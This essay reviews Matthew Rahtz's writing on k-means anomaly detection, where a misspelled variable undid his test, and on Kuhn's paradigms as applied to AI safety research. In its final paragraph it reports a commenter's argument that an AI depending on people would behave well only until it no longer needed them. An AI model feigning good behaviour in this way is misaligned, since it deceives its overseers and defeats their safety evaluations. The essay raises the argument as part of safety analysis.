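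To test a signal, the program replaces each segment with the nearest shape in the library and joins the shapes. A large difference from the original signal indicates an anomaly. Before clustering, Rahtz multiplies the segments by a squared sine curve, which fades them to zero at both ends. He later overlaps the shapes by half their length. The overlapping curves add up to almost exactly 1, because sin² + cos² = 1, so the joins are smooth.

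The largest error on the unaltered EKG was 12.4. Rahtz then set five measurements to zero, and the largest error rose to 55.6, which he took as a successful detection. But his code saves the reconstruction of the altered signal under a misspelled name, "recontruction", and then calculates the error from "reconstruction", which still holds the result for the clean signal. The 55.6 is therefore the height of the reconstructed clean heartbeat at one of the points he had set to zero. A real monitoring system has no clean version to compare with, so Rahtz never tests the detector in the post. The 12.4 is also lower than he should expect on new data, since he measured it on data the clusters had learned from.

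In InfluxData's tutorial *Why Use K-Means for Time Series Data?*, Anais Dotis-Georgiou reuses Rahtz's code and data and calls his post "pretty awesome". She reconstructs the altered signal, as he had meant to, and sets the alarm threshold at an error of 13.1, slightly above his 12.4.

The second half of the tutorial explains why using k-means this way could be a bad idea. The algorithm starts from random centres and can settle on poor ones. It also treats each time step as a dimension, which causes trouble when measurements arrive at irregular intervals. The nearest centre isn't always the right match, either. In the conference talk *K-means for anomaly detection*, Dotis-Georgiou (2019) recommended simple statistics for one-off peaks and machine learning only for anomalies that depend on context or on a whole stretch of data.

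Two of Rahtz's readers, Majid al-Dosari and Eamonn Keogh, had a more basic objection. They referred him to *Clustering of Time Series Subsequences is Meaningless*, which argues that clusters made from overlapping segments are essentially random. Rahtz put a warning near the top of the post about using the method in practice, though he says the post still works as an introduction to clustering. dtaianomaly's *KMeansAnomalyDetector* still applies k-means to sliding windows in much the same way.

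## What did he take from Thomas Kuhn for AI safety, and why did he come to doubt it?

The readers who objected to Rahtz's post on anomaly detection doubted its whole approach rather than pointing out a bug. Thomas Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) is about doubts of this kind on the scale of a whole science. In his review of the book, Rahtz asks what AI safety could learn from it.

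Rahtz came to the book through a talk with his supervisor about how much impact a researcher can expect to have. The supervisor had learned from Kuhn how hard it is to have a really new idea after a long time in a field, so that such ideas often have to come from outsiders. Rahtz then remembered a forum comment about MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studied the mathematics of how an ideal AI should reason. The comment replied to a post on whether MIRI's trouble in explaining its research was a sign that the research was wrong. It described four stages:

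1. One researcher has a glimmer of an idea and can't put it into words.
2. The researcher can share it with a few officemates who think alike.
3. Many people in the field read the work and find it interesting, but they don't agree on its value.
4. The work is clear, and everyone in the field recognises its value.

The commenter took from Kuhn that no work gets past stage 3 in a "preparadigm" field, and thought AI safety was such a field.

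Rahtz doesn't name the commenter or the post, but his description fits Daniel Dewey's *My current thoughts on MIRI's "highly reliable agent design" work* (2017). The comment isn't among the replies on the Effective Altruism Forum, but it may come from LessWrong, where Dewey's post also appeared.

Dewey led technical AI safety work at Open Philanthropy, which gave MIRI grants. He and his colleagues had spent more than 100 hours trying to write a detailed case for this part of MIRI's research, but found none that persuaded them. He put the chance that it would be very helpful at around 10%, partly because few AI researchers championed it. If the commenter is right, this lack of support is a weak reason for doubt, because good work in a pre-paradigm field also lacks general recognition. But Dewey points out that AI researchers had taken up other MIRI topics, such as how to build an AI that tolerates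 correction, so MIRI was able to win them over. He also gives an example that counts against his own reasoning, saying he was pretty sure that MIRI had significantly advanced decision theory, although few philosophers had noticed.

### Kuhn's six stages

When Kuhn wrote, people mostly saw science as a steady accumulation of facts. Rahtz sums up Kuhn's alternative in six stages:

1. **Pre-paradigm.** Nobody agrees on what the problem is. Many frameworks compete, and not much gets done.
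2. **Paradigm formation.** One framework gets far enough ahead to convince people to work on it, though it doesn't solve everything.
3. **Normal science.** Most researchers fill in the details, collect facts and answer open questions.
4. **Crisis.** Problems with the paradigm start to emerge.
5. **Revolution.** Someone proposes a different paradigm.
6. **Acceptance.** The field switches, sometimes slowly, and goes back to normal science.

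Kuhn used "paradigm" in more than one way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn*, it sometimes means everything a scientific community shares, including its theories, values and instruments. In a narrower sense it means a model solution that others imitate, such as Lavoisier's use of the balance in chemistry. A model solution suggests new puzzles and ways to solve them, and gives researchers a standard for judging the answers. It can also end the pre-paradigm stage, when one school's solution to a shared problem is impressive enough to win over its rivals' followers. They adopt the school's theories and methods along with the solution, so the school doesn't first have to win an argument about fundamentals.

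### Priestley's test for good air

Rahtz found the stages less interesting than Kuhn's stories of people who failed to change their point of view. In one, Joseph Priestley, who was among the first to produce oxygen, mistook it for particularly pure air, partly because of a standard test of air quality. The experimenter mixed the sample with nitric oxide over water and measured how much gas remained. Better air left less gas.

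Rahtz explains that the nitric oxide combines with oxygen and that the product dissolves in the water. (He calls the product nitrous oxide, which is laughing gas. It is nitrogen dioxide.) The reaction is

2 NO + O₂ → 2 NO₂

so each litre of oxygen removes two litres of nitric oxide. Suppose the usual recipe is two litres of the sample to one of nitric oxide, and that all the nitrogen dioxide dissolves. The volumes left over are then:

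| Sample (2 litres) | With 1 litre of nitric oxide | With 4 litres |
|---|---|---|
| Stale air, 15% oxygen | 2.10 | 5.10 |
| Ordinary air, 21% oxygen | 1.74 | 4.74 |
| Pure oxygen | 1.50 | 0 |

With the usual recipe, pure oxygen looks like slightly better air. One litre of nitric oxide can remove only half a litre of oxygen, so every sample with more than 25% oxygen leaves the same 1.5 litres. The test worked well for all the kinds of air that people knew about, but it couldn't detect anything much better. Priestley could have discovered the problem by testing the remaining gas with a flame, which burns brightly in oxygen and goes out in nitrogen. Much later, and partly by accident, he tried four times as much nitric oxide and found that almost nothing remained. Kuhn argues that by trusting the recipe, Priestley had also assumed that no gas like oxygen existed.

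Rahtz's other chemical example doesn't fit his lesson as well. Some metals gain weight when roasted, because they take up oxygen, and he presents this as an anomaly that chemists glossed over until Lavoisier. But according to the passage he quotes, they had a decent excuse, because they didn't always use weight to measure the quantity of matter, and most things, such as wood, get lighter when they burn. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review: The Structure Of Scientific Revolutions* (2019), which Rahtz thinks may have put him off finishing his own review, offers a different reading of the same passage, in which the gain in weight only became an anomaly when Lavoisier's generation decided that weight shouldn't change without a reason.

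A paradigm can also change which explanations people accept. Seventeenth-century scientists wanted to explain everything by particles pushing on one another, so gravity, which acts at a distance, looked to them like a return to the occult. But they couldn't do without Newton's physics, and they gradually got used to it. By the 1740s students of electricity could talk about attraction at a distance without being laughed at, and this helped them recognise that a charged body can charge another without touching it.

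### Two papers on untrained networks

Rahtz adds an example from his own field. A convolutional network, then the standard kind for images, applies the same small filters across the whole picture. Researchers often pretrain one on a large collection of photographs before using it for something else, and the obvious explanation for its success is that it learned something useful from them. Somebody who believes this might never think of trying an untrained network. Two papers from 2018 did try it, and Rahtz concludes from them that the success of pretrained networks comes more from their convolutional structure than from their training.

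Neither paper supports so strong a claim. In *Deep Image Prior*, Dmitry Ulyanov, Andrea Vedaldi and Victor Lempitsky gave a network random settings and trained it to reproduce a single damaged picture. It reproduced the natural-looking parts sooner than the noise, so stopping early gave a cleaner picture. The network's structure alone therefore does favour natural images. But the network still has to be fitted to each picture, and networks trained on many photographs remained better at some jobs, such as enlarging small images.

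*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, by Julius Adebayo and colleagues, is about a different problem. A saliency map is meant to highlight the pixels that mattered most to a network's decision. When Adebayo and colleagues replaced a trained network's settings with random ones, some methods of making these maps still produced nearly the same map, so their maps can't reveal much about what the network has learned. Other methods passed the test. A network with random settings can't recognise objects, so the result is evidence against those maps rather than against training.

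A simpler objection is that a pretrained network and a random one can have exactly the same structure, so structure can't explain why the pretrained one does better. Rahtz's practical advice to try the untrained network is still good. Like changing the recipe in Priestley's test, it is an easy experiment that people skip because they think they know the result.

### The usefulness of a wrong theory

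Rahtz was surprised to learn from Kuhn's chapter on how sciences get started how much people can achieve with a flawed paradigm. Some early students of electricity thought it was a fluid. They could hardly explain electrical attraction and repulsion, but several had the idea of bottling the fluid, which led to the Leyden jar, a glass vessel that stores electric charge. Kuhn thinks someone exploring at random might never have discovered the jar.

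Benjamin Franklin developed the idea into a theory in which electricity flows from a body with too much fluid to one with too little. He attributed repulsion to the extra fluid, so he couldn't explain why two bodies that both lack fluid also repel each other. His theory was still the first to gain wide acceptance. Researchers could then build special equipment and study a few effects in detail instead of worrying about every electrical effect at once. Rahtz recognised this from his own studying. He had learned from the writer Scott Young to guess as early as possible when confused, because correcting a wrong guess is faster than rereading until everything makes sense.

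This conflicts less than it first seems to with the story about Priestley, because the Leyden jar came from one school among several, at a time when researchers in the field agreed on very little. So a research group may need a definite theory to work with, but it doesn't need everyone else to share it. Several groups in AI safety could each work from a different flawed theory, and the field wouldn't be stuck if one of those theories failed.

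They would still have to choose their theories. *Does your paradigm beget new, good, paradigms?* suggests asking whether a line of safety research is likely to lead to better paradigms, as well as whether it looks tractable now. Franklin's theory easily passes this test in hindsight, but according to the post, people may not be able to answer the question in advance.

### Rahtz's second thoughts

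In 2018 Rahtz concluded that AI safety should be wary of getting locked into a paradigm too soon. He also thought it might be better for people to study something else for a while before going into safety, because otherwise they would learn RL and be stuck with that way of thinking.

By 2021 he wasn't sure about either conclusion, or about whether people are so inflexible. He had seen colleagues at DeepMind "grapple enthusiastically" with Cartesian Frames, which he considers about as far from the standard view of RL as one can get. He ends by doubting that the book has any practical implications, though he still recommends it.

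Scott Garrabrant of MIRI published Cartesian Frames in 2020. The framework represents a situation as a set of choices an agent could make, a set of ways its environment could be, and a table showing which world results from each combination. RL takes the boundary between agent and environment as given, whereas Cartesian Frames lets a researcher draw it in different places and use the table to work out what the agent can control or observe.

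The anecdote refutes the idea that people trained in RL can't take an interest in anything else, but it shows little else. Rahtz doesn't say how many colleagues he means or whether any of them changed their research, and people who choose to read MIRI's mathematics are probably not typical RL researchers. People may also be able to understand a rival theory without being able to accept it. Priestley, for example, understood Lavoisier's chemistry well enough to argue against it for the rest of his life.

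The discussion under Dewey's post has a better example of flexibility. One commenter notes that Paul Christiano, who wanted to train AI systems on human reasoning and feedback, had started out with MIRI's approach and moved towards machine learning. But the same commenter also gives a reason to keep some of Rahtz's old worry, arguing that Christiano's approach was more likely to fail in a way that many people would overlook because it was closer to ordinary machine learning, and "we're all blinded by the same paradigm". A reply noted that all four technical advisors on Open Philanthropy's MIRI grant had a background in machine learning or favoured approaches based on it, so the group could have had a blind spot even if each of them was open-minded.

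That is an argument for a mixture of backgrounds, but not necessarily for sending newcomers away to study something else for years. The field can also attract people who are already experts elsewhere, though for a long time it was bad at this. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, the AI professor David Krueger recalls that until quite recently most academics considered alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, who studies how models work internally, compares their suspicion to how people feel about someone trying to recruit them to a religion. Safety research has since gained acceptance as the idea of transformative AI has become more mainstream.

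### Is AI safety still pre-paradigm?

Dovetail's undated wiki entry *Pre-paradigmatic* describes alignment as a field without generally accepted concepts, theories or methods. Dovetail works on agent foundations, the mathematical study of what agents are, and many of its projects are attempts to find the right definitions. The entry adds that people broadly agree on a cluster of problems. This makes the field less confused than the pre-paradigm stage as Rahtz summarizes it, where nobody agrees even on the problem.

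The low agreement among the safety researchers who first scored the *TASTE* proposals also somewhat supports the label, since a shared model solution should give them a standard for such judgements. But reviewers in established sciences often disagree too, so the result would mean more with a comparison from another field.

Kuhn's evidence is thin, which is one reason not to rely on him. The reviewer at Slate Star Codex complains that a book about how all science works has only about five examples, and that Kuhn doesn't explain them. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to predict the future of AI safety from Kuhn's stages, though it matters less to someone who only wants a name for a field without agreed methods.

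Another objection is that Kuhn wrote about people trying to understand nature, while safety researchers want to build something that works. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* (2026) compares alignment with engineering projects, rating it harder than developing steam engines but probably easier than the Apollo programme, and guesses that 10–20% of the work is done. The steam engine supports the objection, because engineers built working ones for about a century before anyone had a science of thermodynamics. Apollo supports it less, because its engineers already had Newton's physics. Steam engineers could also learn from boilers that exploded, and safety researchers can't count on learning that way if a single failure of a very capable AI could be catastrophic.

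Calling a field "pre-paradigm" can also become an excuse for work that never produces a testable result. Kuhn doesn't support this. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account, a school wins by solving a problem that its rivals also recognise. A group that takes the label seriously should therefore look for results that would impress people outside the group.

By 2026 some people thought that AI safety had a paradigm. Richard Ngo's *What just happened?* (2026) describes a "pragmatic alignment" paradigm that helped the three leading AI companies advance towards human-level AI in the name of safety. In Ngo's view, the distinction between alignment research and research that makes AI more capable has lost most of its meaning as a result. Rahtz had a similar fear in 2018, though he was worried about what researchers would fail to see, while Ngo objects to how the research was used.

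The field has grown. According to *AI in 2025*, more than 300 people came to an alignment workshop in San Diego in December 2025, the largest its organisers had held. Kuhn associated new societies and journals with a field's first paradigm, but a large workshop can bring together people who don't share one.

Some AI safety work now looks a lot like normal science. Chen and colleagues' AI agents, for example, worked on known failures with fixed benchmarks. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) likewise reports that models are becoming more aligned on several measures, including how well they follow their developers' specifications, but not fast enough to keep up with the rising stakes.

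These may not be the right measures. A commenter on Dewey's post argued in 2017 that an AI that depends on people has a reason to behave well until it no longer needs them. Researchers who take this argument seriously don't think good scores on today's models can show whether a much more capable one would be safe. There is still no test that both they and the optimists would accept.
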